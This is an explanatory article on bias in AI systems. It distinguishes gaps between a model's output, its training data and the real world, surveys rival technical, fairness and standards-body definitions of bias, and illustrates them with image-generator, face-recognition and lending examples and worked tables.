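# Bias in AI systems: departures from the training data and departures from the real world

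## The real world, the training data and the model's output

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference between its outputs and a reference, which may be the facts about the world, the data the system learned from, or someone's view of what the outputs should be. Random errors are noise rather than bias. For example, an image generator is biased if it draws too few women nearly every day, but not if it draws slightly too many one day and slightly too few the next. People have alleged bias in systems for face recognition, medical diagnosis, credit scoring, screening job applicants, and generating text or images.

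People who call an AI system biased do not all mean the same thing. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), most definitions compare an algorithm's results with "truth" or "fact". In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call "biased" an overloaded word and observe that in the popular media it has come to mean that a model performs unjustifiably worse for a disadvantaged group. Both usages are legitimate, but it is a mistake to measure one kind of difference and draw a conclusion about another. The easiest way to see this mistake is to follow how a machine-learning system arrives at its outputs.

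### From a population to an output

In machine learning, an algorithm learns rules for making decisions from examples rather than following rules written by people. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the process with a system for approving loans. The developers start with a target population, the people or cases in the real world on which they intend to use the system, such as everyone in one state who will apply for a loan. They cannot collect complete data on all of these people, so they collect records on some of them, covering income, occupation, debts, and whether the person repaid an earlier loan. These records are the training data. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its predictions match the recorded repayments as closely as it can. Given a new applicant's details,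 the model outputs a probability of repayment, which the lender turns into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off.

Any real-world figure for an occupation depends on which workers are counted. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, with US workforce statistics. Janitors and building cleaners are about 29% female, while maids and housekeeping cleaners are about 89% female, so for "cleaner" the paper used a weighted figure of 46% and advised caution about it. "Scientist" raised a similar problem, since the broad category is 48% female while physicists are around 20% and psychologists around 75%.

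A distribution is the set of values something can take, together with how often each value occurs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives the distribution of apparent gender in a collection of 400 million captioned web images. Of the roughly 200 million human figures that automatic methods could classify, about 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. A dataset has many distributions at once. It could contain equal numbers of men and women overall but very few women among the people captioned "engineer".

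A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from the truth. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* distinguishes labels from "ground truth", which it defines as "the thing that actually happened". In its example, someone who wants to predict rain but has no rain records might use photographs of people carrying umbrellas instead. Where people carry umbrellas against the sun, the labels would be wrong, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would be wrong about the weather too.

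A subgroup is a part of the population or the data whose members share one or more attributes, such as sex, age or race. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a group. If 8 of every 100 borrowers under thirty default, their base rate of default is 8%. Base rates can differ between subgroups even when the records contain no errors.

Developers also divide their data. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, they split a dataset of 1,000 people into 600 for fitting the model (the training set), 100 for choosing between versions of it, and 300 held back until the end (the test set). The test set helps them detect a model that has memorised its examples and fails on new ones. It is much less likely to reveal a flaw in the data as a whole, because the 300 people came from the same source as the 600. If a lender's records leave out rural applicants, so does the test set, and the model can score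 highly without being tested on any rural applicants.

Developers train language models in several rounds, each with its own data, so "the training data" can refer to several collections with different proportions of women among the engineers in them. The first round uses a large body of ordinary text. In the later rounds, called post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour with chosen examples, preferences or rewards. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes the post-training sequence for OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI: fine-tuning on a set of instructions, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then training on tasks whose solutions a program can verify.

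### One example, three differences

In a hypothetical country, 20% of engineers are women. A company there trains an image generator on captioned photographs from the web. Women appear in 15% of the training images that show engineers. Somebody then asks the model several thousand times for a picture of an engineer, and women appear in 10% of the results.

Three subtractions are possible.

| What one compares | Figures | Difference | Name |
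|---|---|---|---|
| Output with world | 10% and 20% | 10 points too few women | Bias against the real world |
| Data with world | 15% and 20% | 5 points too few women | Data bias |
| Output with data | 10% and 15% | 5 points too few women | Learning bias |

Data bias existed before training. It came from the photographers, the websites and whoever assembled the collection. Learning bias arose later, somewhere between the images and the finished model. (Other writers use "learning bias" differently. Wong (2022) uses it in *Biases*, a set of course notes, for error caused by a learning algorithm's built-in assumptions.) In this country, the learning bias also enlarged an existing skew, since women were already scarce in the data and became scarcer in the output. This special case is called bias amplification.

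The differences can vary independently. If the model had drawn women 15% of the time, it would have matched its training images and shown no learning bias, but it would still have misrepresented the country's engineers. At 20%, it would have matched the labour statistics but departed from its training data by five points in women's favour. In the original example, the two five-point gaps add up to the total of ten, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

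Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared an early version of Stable Diffusion with the public image collection it was trained on. Women were 25% of the engineers in the sampled training images and 10% of those in the generated images. Gupta and Brown put women at 16% of US engineers. If the US workforce is the target population, which is debatable for a model trained on images from all over the English-language web, then women were overrepresented in the training data and underrepresented in the output. A critic who saw only the output and the labour statistics would probably have wrongly blamed the training images for the shortage of women.

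The training-data figure needs to be defined as carefully as the real-world one, because it also depends on what is counted. When Seshadri and colleagues counted only the training images whose captions, like their own prompts, did not mention gender, the share of women among engineers fell to 10% and the gap for engineers disappeared.

The figure for the training data is often missing. Outsiders can look up labour statistics and run a model repeatedly, but they cannot count the images in a company's private collection. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) could not tell whether data or design accounted for the differences it found in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because the company had not disclosed its data sources or the model's design. Many researchers have therefore used official statistics instead. Girrbach and colleagues point out that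 earlier studies of how bias passes from data to image models used US labour figures as a stand-in for the training data. The term "bias amplification" has also come to be used for comparisons with official statistics. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies it to the result of subtracting the share of women in generated pictures from their share in the US workforce. In the terms used in the table, that result is bias against the real world, and it does not show whether the model amplified anything in its data.

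### The comparison with an ideal

A model's output can also be compared with an ideal that is not part of the chain. For example, someone may hold that an image generator should show women and men equally often, whatever the actual makeup of the profession. The invented model falls 40 points short of that ideal.

Researchers commonly measure bias as distance from an even split. Seshadri and colleagues define it as distance from a 50% share, and Gupta and Brown use the same distance as a "stereotype score" alongside their comparison with the workforce. The two measures can give different results for the same images. In the newest of the four models that Gupta and Brown tested, 55% of the generated teachers were women, which is within the margin of error of an even split. But 74% of US elementary school teachers are women, so the model generated far too few women by the workforce measure. Raising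 the share to 74% would match the workforce but move the model further from an even split.

The ideal differs from the other references in the kind of argument that could support it. The figures of 20%, 15% and 10% are counts. People can dispute how the counting was done, and the trouble with cleaners shows that they will, but settling such a dispute requires no view about justice. No count yields the 50%, so someone has to choose it, perhaps because women are half of humanity, or because children who ask for a picture of an engineer should see that the job is open to them. Someone else might prefer the share of women among this year's engineering graduates as the ideal. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) makes the general point that defining how the world ought to look requires a philosophical concept.

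Mitchell and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why better data cannot replace that judgement. Models that predict reoffending usually learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If someone could measure crime perfectly instead, the data would be free of statistical bias but might still be biased in the moral sense, because crime rates also depend on how a society treats its members and on what it defines as a crime. Historical bias is an injustice in the world that accurate data record and an accurate model repeats. All three subtractions in the table could equal zero for such a model.

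A value judgement can also be implicit. Researchers can measure the gap between a model's output and the labour market without any moral premise, but if they tell the developers to close that gap, they assume that the pictures should look like the labour market.

### Skewed shares and unequal accuracy

All the figures for engineers so far measure the share of the output that shows a given group. They don't measure accuracy, which is how often the outputs are right for members of a group. A system can be more accurate for one group than for another even when every share looks fine.

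Police face search in the United Kingdom has been less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the tool that officers use to search the Police National Database for a face. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is absent from the database returns a match anyway. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the tool's lower accuracy settings, the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The government replied, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026)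 found that demographic differences also persist in the latest face recognition results from the US standards institute.

A program can report the correct share of women and still be wrong more often about women than about men. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 photographs of engineers from the invented country by sex. The photographs show 200 women and 800 men, and the program mistakes 40 of the women for men and 40 of the men for women. The errors offset each other, so the program reports 200 women, which is the right share. But it misclassifies 20% of the women and 5% of the men.

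Now suppose the program has the same 10% error rate for everyone. It mistakes 20 women for men and 80 men for women, so it reports 260 women, a share of 26%, which is six points too high. The excess comes entirely from the difference in group size, because with four times as many men as women, the same error rate mistakes more men for women than women for men.

The appropriate measure of bias depends on the task. Each photograph in a police search shows a particular person, so a match is either correct or incorrect. A request for "a photo of an engineer" has no single correct answer, so one picture of a man is not an error. Bias of this kind can be measured only across many pictures, for example as the share that show men.

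Neither measure identifies a cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it had too few examples, adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's program for rating job applicants rejects women far more often than men. He tries the same remedy and collects many more applications from women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings given by people and the new applications come with the same kind of ratings. Both colleagues saw that their systems did badly by women, but they could not have known from that alone which remedy would work.

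Public statements about biased systems rarely make these distinctions. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said that the office had learned of "historical bias in the algorithm". The published error rates show that the tool made more false matches for some groups than for others. By themselves, they don't show whether the fault lay in the photographs used to develop it, the way its makers trained it, or the setting at which the testers ran it. Calling a system biased, without more detail, leaves unclear which comparison the speaker has in mind and what that comparison shows about the cause.

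## The conflicting definitions of bias

"Bias" has several technical meanings besides its everyday one. *Bias by Design?*, a 2025 paper on AI in healthcare, notes that the field has no standard definition of it. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) collected 6,520 articles on AI and bias and found 18 topics, using a program that groups abstracts by the words that tend to occur together. Some researchers treat bias as a wrong done to people, and others as a statistical setting that an engineer can adjust. The method may make the field look more divided than it is, because researchers who use "bias" to mean different things do not necessarily disagree.

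### Three technical meanings

The least contentious bias is a number inside a neural network. A network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs (x) by weights (w), adds up the results, adds a constant (b), and puts the total through a function (f). The constant is the bias term:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a lender's model has a single unit, which multiplies an applicant's income in thousands of dollars by a weight of 1, adds a bias term, b, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. If b is −30, the model approves everyone who earns more than $30,000. If b is −40, the cut-off rises to $40,000. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces this use of the word to ADALINE, a one-layer network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. The bias term involves no comparison with the world, the data or an ideal, so a network can contain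 millions of bias terms and still treat everyone fairly.

Statistical bias does have a reference, which is the true value of the quantity that someone wants to estimate. If θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E stands for the average over all the datasets that the same method of collection might have produced. Suppose a researcher wants to know the age of the oldest person in a town and uses the oldest age in a random sample of 100 residents. The sample will usually miss the oldest person, and it can never contain anyone older, so the estimate is too low on average. The estimate is biased even though nothing is wrong with the sample. Wong notes that statisticians can usually correct such an error with a mathematical adjustment.

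Every learning system needs inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in Waters and Honenberger, 2025, *AI biases as asymmetries*). Suppose a lender has four records, in which borrowers earning $20,000 and $40,000 defaulted and borrowers earning $60,000 and $80,000 repaid. The rules "people who earn more than $50,000 repay" and "only people who earn exactly $60,000 or $80,000 repay" both fit all four records. The records alone can't determine which rule is right about an applicant who earns $70,000, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as knowledge of lending or a preference for simple rules.

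Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, express the same idea as a search:

f* = the f in Ω that minimises Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the recorded information about borrower i, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and f(xᵢ) is the prediction. Ω is the set of rules that the program may consider, and restricting that set is an inductive bias. If Ω is too large, the program can pick a rule that fits chance patterns in the data. If Ω is too small, for example because it contains only straight lines when the true relation is a curve, even the best available rule fits badly. This does not show that any particular inductive bias is good. Waters and Honenberger point out that at least one of the rules that fit the training examples will get every new case wrong.

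### Two kinds of biased data

Data are unrepresentative when they differ systematically from the target population, as with the data bias in the engineer example. Hellström and colleagues call this "sampling bias" and give the example of Street Bump, a phone app that detects potholes and reports them to the city. Its data overrepresent roads in neighbourhoods where many people own smartphones.

Data are unbalanced when some groups appear in them more often than others. The reference here is an even split, and the population doesn't come into it. Hellström and colleagues give a formula for a group g and a thing o that appears with it, such as women and cooking:

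b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

The score for women is the number of times cooking appears with women divided by the number of times it appears with any of the groups. With two groups, a score above one half counts as bias. If 60 pictures of cooking show a woman and 40 show a man, the score for women is 0.6. The formula does not use data on who cooks in real life.

The two definitions conflict whenever groups differ in size in the population, because a dataset then can't be both representative and balanced. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset meant for adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A perfectly representative sample of 10,000 contains 500 pregnant people and 9,500 others, so it is unbalanced. Adding 9,000 more records of pregnant people would balance the groups but make the dataset unrepresentative.

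Suresh and Guttag nonetheless call both problems "representation bias", because even with perfect sampling a model has fewer examples of the 5% to learn from and so will probably be less reliable for them. This grouping helps a developer predict where a model will fail, but it is less helpful for checking whether the data match the world.

### Unfair treatment

Most research on bias in machine learning is about social discrimination, according to Hellström and colleagues. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a literature review, credits Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems, in 1996. They applied the word to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A single bad decision is not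 systematic. A bank that refuses loans to everyone with a very low income is systematic, but few people would call it unfair. Bias in this sense is therefore a departure from an idea of fair treatment.

Researchers have tried to turn that idea into formulas. Hellström and colleagues list nine statistical conditions and treat a violation of each as a separate type of bias. In the two below, Ŷ = 1 means that the system's output is yes, y = 0 means that the correct answer was no, and A is the group.

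P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, y = 0)

The first condition, demographic parity, requires the system to give a yes to the same share of each group. The second requires equal false positive rates, meaning that among the people who should get a no, the same share of each group wrongly gets a yes. Some of the nine conditions conflict, so reducing one bias increases another. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, is biased by some of the conditions and fair by others.

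The second formula also treats the recorded answers as correct. If those answers are the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers, a model can satisfy the condition perfectly by copying them. Hellström and colleagues say that such a model is exactly as biased as the real world. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recorded answers, but it assumes that the groups should get equal results.

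### Four meanings of "learning bias"

"Learning bias" has at least four meanings. Suppose a lender uses a straight line to predict default from age, when the true relation is a curve.

For Hellström and colleagues, learning bias is another name for inductive bias, so it is the lender's decision to consider only straight lines. It would exist even if the true relation were straight. For Wong it is the error that results from such a decision:

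E[(μ(x) − E[y|x])²]

In this formula, μ(x) is the model's average prediction for a person with details x, over many possible training sets, and E[y|x] is the true average outcome for such people. This error would be zero if the true relation were a straight line. Suresh and Guttag define learning bias as modelling choices that widen performance gaps between kinds of cases. Using a straight line would count as learning bias only if it made predictions worse for some group, such as young borrowers, than for everyone else. Their examples are methods that protect the privacy of people in the training data and methods that shrink a model. Both tend to reduce accuracy most on cases that are rare in the data.

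The fourth meaning is the gap between training data and output, as in the engineer example. Below, the term has this meaning unless a sentence names another writer's usage. It differs from Wong's meaning because it compares the output with the data instead of the truth. Wong's notes also treat some skews in the data itself as a form of learning bias. This fourth meaning differs from Suresh and Guttag's because shares in the data and the output can differ without any difference in accuracy.

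### Definitions by origin

Suresh and Guttag define each type of bias by the stage at which the harm enters. They kept the word "bias" mainly because earlier writers had used it. Their framework has seven sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data record an unjust or unwanted state of the world | A language program learns from ordinary text to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
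| Representation bias | The data contain too little about part of the population | A disease dataset covers only adults whose doctors thought them ill enough to test |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, or its accuracy varies by group | A factory records more mistakes at the site it monitors most closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment | A general text tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
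| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen differences in performance | A compressed model keeps what it learned about common cases and loses the rare ones |
| Evaluation bias | The test does not resemble the people on whom the system will be used | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face datasets, so failures on them barely lower the score |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | A judge uses a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a sentence |

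The categories overlap, and several of them, including historical bias, are not differences between the world, the data and the output. Evaluation bias, for example, is a fault in the test, and deployment bias is a fault in how people use the system.

Sorting biases by origin helps identify a remedy. In these terms, the heart attack model had representation bias, which more records could reduce, while the program for rating job applicants had measurement bias, which more records could not reduce. For historical bias, Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might deliberately over- or undersample some groups, introducing data bias so that the data no longer reflect the injustice.

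### The official definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has more than one definition of bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes ISO's definition as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) quotes a different ISO definition, "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups" compared with others. Only the first definition requires a true value to compare against. The second applies to any lender that distinguishes between good and bad risks.

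ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report, deals with this breadth by separating "desired" bias, which the system needs to meet its objectives, from "unwanted" bias, which was not intended in those objectives. A follow-up specification, CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), also uses the term "unwanted". So does a draft European standard from November 2026, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which covers bias that the provider and the user organisation do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This makes the specification a reference, which is convenient for engineers because they can test against it. But the people a system is used to judge seldom write its specification, and a company could want a bias that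 those people would call unfair, although legal duties limit which biases it may want.

NIST's definition is broader in a different way. In the NIST report, Schwartz and colleagues argue that the statistical view, which calls a system biased if it is systematically inaccurate, is too narrow to cover the risks. They sort about fifty named biases into three categories: systemic (the practices of institutions), statistical and computational, and human. The human category includes groupthink in the development team and users' complacency about automated advice. The 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC report and the 2022 edition of the NIST report are both still current.

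### Four systems and their verdicts

The table below applies five of the definitions to four systems.

- The first system is a diagnostic model that learned from the perfect sample of adults, 5% of them pregnant, and tends to underestimate illness in pregnant patients.
- The second is an image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the pictures show women. Hellström and colleagues give that figure as the share of women among the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018.
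- The third is the same search after engineers raise the share to 30%. Google reportedly did raise the share of women in its results, although the 30% is invented. The collection of pictures behind both searches is 5% women.
- The fourth is a model that predicts prostate cancer, adapted from Waters and Honenberger. Its training data mirror a patient population that is half men and half women, and its risk estimates are right on average. It gives more false alarms to men, because it hardly ever gives one to a woman.

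| System | Statistical bias in the output | Unrepresentative data | Unbalanced data | Unequal error rates | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | Yes, for pregnant patients | No | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| "CEO" search, 5% women | No | No | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, if the results should show that the job is open to women |
| "CEO" search, 30% women | Yes, by 25 points | No | Yes | Does not apply | Less so, on the same view |
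| Prostate cancer model | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Every row of the table contains both a yes and a no. The engineers who changed the image search made it fairer by one standard but introduced a statistical bias. An auditor who compared only false alarm rates would report that the prostate cancer model is biased against men, but Waters and Honenberger consider the unequal rates acceptable. The table has no column for inductive bias because every system that learns has it.

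### One broad term or several narrow ones

Waters and Honenberger argue for a single broad definition. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, a hiring program that treats equally qualified men and women differently breaks one between groups, and an inaccurate map breaks one between the map and the land. They rejected the simpler definition "deviation from a standard" because it would make every crime a bias.

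On this definition, a bias is not bad in itself. A hospital that gives more care to patients at higher risk is biased, and it should be. Waters and Honenberger give three reasons why a bias might be bad: it makes the system inaccurate, it is unfair, or it departs from a sound procedure such as the rules of probability. The definition lets people agree that a system is biased before they argue about whether that is a problem. It also lets statisticians, psychologists and ethicists use the word in the same sense. However, the word alone conveys very little. Waters and Honenberger accept this, and recommend that anyone who calls a system biased also say which symmetry it breaks and whether that is undesirable, but the word "bias" then adds almost nothing to the explanation.

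Lindloff and Siegert distinguish bias from discrimination. They imagine a model that helps design a school curriculum and is trained on a survey of every child in the world, so no group is over- or underrepresented. The model applies the same standard to a physically disabled boy and a girl who rarely speaks as it does to everyone else. They conclude that the model is unbiased but discriminates, and that discrimination means sorting people by characteristics irrelevant to the task.

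The example shows that representative data are not enough for fairness. It is less convincing as a case of a model without bias, since Suresh and Guttag's aggregation bias describes exactly this fault, and complete data do not force anyone to set a single standard. Relevance is also often disputed. Lindloff and Siegert's own final scheme lists discrimination as the "bad" form of social bias, so it does not keep the two terms separate.

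Emory and Grossman, writing for lawyers and judges, propose three terms. "Positive-tendency bias" is a useful tendency, such as autocorrect favoring "the" over "teh". "Statistical bias" is inaccuracy, and "discriminatory bias" is unfair treatment of protected groups. They illustrate the difference between useful and unfair tendencies with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die is cheating, but pupils may use it if their teacher has promised them better grades for rolling sixes by any means. The weighting is the same in both cases, so measuring the die could not show which use is unfair.

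The claim that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias is hard to reconcile with historical bias, where a perfectly accurate model repeats an injustice. A lawyer who relied on this claim might think that a system with no statistical error could not discriminate.

Hellström and colleagues favour many narrow terms for bias. With only one term, one of their results would have to be stated as "more bias leads to less bias". A developer can remove from Ω, the set of possible rules, every rule that breaks a chosen fairness condition and then search the rest. This strengthens the inductive bias, because the program has fewer rules to choose from, and reduces what they call "model bias", or bias in the finished system.

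Narrow terms also fail when different fields define them differently, as the four meanings of "learning bias" and the conflicting uses of "statistical bias" show. An overfitted model has memorised accidents in its training data. In the textbook trade-off between bias and variance, such a model typically has low bias but high variance, meaning that its predictions change too much from one training set to another. Emory and Grossman, however, list overfitting under statistical bias, as do Schwartz and colleagues. An engineer and a lawyer who agree about what a model does could therefore still disagree about whether it has statistical bias.

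## Why a deviation from the real world does not show its source

In the engineer example, the model draws too few women: 10% of the engineers in its output are women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics. Without the figure for the training images, we can't tell whether the shortage came from those images, from the way the model learned, or from both.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the idea that bias originates in the data a common misconception, especially outside research on fairness. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rejects the common claim that biased language models merely mirror their training data, mainly because studies typically find stronger biases in the outputs than in the data. It adds that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a preference it describes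 as unlikely to come from the data. This example is weaker evidence, because only examining the data could show whether the preference came from there.

### One total and two unknown parts

The total difference is the sum of two others:

output − world = (output − data) + (data − world)

The data figure is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels, and the equation holds for any three numbers. Bias relative to the real world is therefore learning bias plus data bias.

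Someone who knows only the output and the world has one equation with two unknowns, the learning bias and the data bias. If women's share is 10% in the output and 20% in the world, their share of the training images could be anything from 0% to 100%. The learning bias could therefore be anything from +10 to −90 points, and the data bias anything from −20 to +80 points, as long as the two add up to −10.

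The table gives four hypothetical generators in the same country. A minus sign means too few women.

| Generator | Data | Output | Learning bias (output − data) | Data bias (data − world) | Total (output − world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 30% | 10% | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| D | 30% | 20% | −10 | +10 | 0 |

Women make up 10% of the people in the output of A, B and C. Generating more pictures would make that estimate more precise, but it would reveal nothing about the training images. The models still need different repairs, because A needs better images and B needs a better training method. C's training images already contain too many women, but the model produces too few. If C's developers blamed the images and brought them into line with the labour statistics, the share of women in the output would probably fall below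 10%.

D's pictures match the country's engineers exactly, so an auditor who compared them with labour statistics would find nothing wrong, even though the data and the learning are each off by ten points in opposite directions.

Differences in opposite directions also occur in real systems. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* describes a test in which OLMo 3 wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not state the workers' gender. The model made the workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Most of the occupations appeared in the fine-tuning data mainly in connection with men, so an excess of women in that data does not explain the result. The model already leaned female before fine-tuning, and that lean may have come from the earlier training text.

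The name of a measure can encourage guesses about the source of a deviation. The "amplification gap" that Gupta and Brown report compares a model's output with the workforce rather than with the training data. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but 31% of those drawn by SDXL, one of the Stable Diffusion models, so the gap is −61 points. SDXL could have exaggerated a skew in its training images, but it could also have copied training images in which 31% of the hair stylists were women.

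Even with access to the data, the division depends on which data one counts. With an output of 10% women and Gupta and Brown's workforce figure of 16%, the two counts of engineers by Seshadri and colleagues give these results:

| Training images counted | Learning bias | Data bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled images (25% women) | −15 | +9 | −6 |
| Only those whose captions don't mention gender (10% women) | 0 | −6 | −6 |

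The total stays the same, but the data bias changes sign. The full count describes the collection better, but the narrower count is the fairer test of what the model learned to draw, because the captions it covers resemble the prompts.

### Correcting only the data

Suppose D's developers notice that women are 30% of the engineers in their training images but only 20% of the country's engineers. They remove images until the shares match, then retrain the model in the same way. If women's share of the engineers in the output is still ten points below their share in the data, it drops from 20% to 10%. If it is still two thirds of their share in the data, it drops to about 13%. Either way, correcting a real fault in the data has made an accurate generator inaccurate.

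Nobody could predict which of these would happen. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, points out that developers can't yet work out which changes to the data would produce a desired output, so they have to use trial and error.

Similar problems occur outside AI. Scientific American's *Are climate change models becoming more accurate and less reliable?* describes researchers who were predicting how a molecule diffuses. When they added the shapes the molecule takes in water, their calculation became more realistic but its predictions got worse. The article suggests that errors had probably been cancelling each other out and no longer did, though the new factor also brought its own uncertainty.

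Developers sometimes create an offset on purpose. *When AIs must overcome the data* (Varoquaux, 2024) reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, models consistently predicted hospital stays that were too short. The models had learned only from completed stays, and the most seriously ill patients were still in hospital. The standard remedy is to give more weight to the few patients who have been ill for a long time. A model corrected this way departs from its data to match the world, as D does. If the hospital later supplied complete records and nobody removed the weights, the model would predict stays that were too long.

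The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains a theory of fairness, proposed by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian in 2016, in which the same thing happens. They trace a decision from the qualities that matter, such as an applicant's diligence, through records of those qualities, such as school grades, to the result. If grades understate one group's diligence, a university has to handle that group's grades differently to treat equally diligent applicants alike. They call a large group difference between records and decisions "direct discrimination", so the university could need it to avoid discriminating overall.

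### The same problem in prediction errors

Shares are a suitable measure for image generators. For models that predict something about individuals, researchers often use the squared error instead, which also does not show the source of a deviation, though in a slightly different way.

Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability f(x) that a borrower with details x will default. Let y be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. As before, μ(x) is the average prediction over many possible training sets. The true conditional mean, m(x) = E[y|x], is the share of people with details x in the target population who default.

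The derivation, which Wong sets out, adds and subtracts a term twice. Start with μ, leaving out the x for brevity:

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − μ)²] + E[(μ − y)²] + 2E[(f − μ)(μ − y)]

The last term is zero. Over many training sets, f is above μ as much as it is below, and the choice of training set has no effect on whether a new borrower defaults. Now add and subtract m in the remaining term that contains y:

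E[(μ − y)²] = E[(μ − m)²] + E[(m − y)²] + 2E[(μ − m)(m − y)]

The last term is zero again, because among people with the same details y averages to m. Putting the two together gives

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − μ)²] + E[(μ − m)²] + E[(m − y)²]

or, in words, expected squared error = variance + squared bias + noise. The variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training set rather than another. The noise is the part that no model could remove using the same details, because people with identical details still behave differently.

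For example, suppose 20% of a group of borrowers default, so m = 0.20. Half of the possible training sets lead to a prediction of 0.05 and the other half to 0.15, so μ = 0.10. The variance is 0.0025, the squared bias is (0.10 − 0.20)² = 0.01, and the noise is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Their sum, 0.1725, is the expected squared error.

The squared bias compares the average prediction with the truth about the target population and has no term for the training data. If the lender's records understate defaults, μ falls and the squared bias grows, just as it would if the records were right and the model had learned badly from them. Wong calls the squared bias "learning bias", but in the terms used here it is closer to bias against the real world.

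One can try to separate the two sources by inserting the data's own conditional mean. Let g be the share of people with details x who default according to the records. Then μ − m = (μ − g) + (g − m), as in the identity for shares, but squaring it produces a third term:

(μ − m)² = (μ − g)² + (g − m)² + 2(μ − g)(g − m)

The earlier cross terms vanished because one factor in each averaged to zero. Here both factors are fixed numbers for any given x, so their product remains unless one of them is zero. The products can cancel when averaged over many kinds of borrowers, but this is not guaranteed.

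The next table keeps the true default rate at 0.20.

| Records (g) | Average prediction (μ) | Model part (μ − g)² | Data part (g − m)² | Cross term | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | +0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

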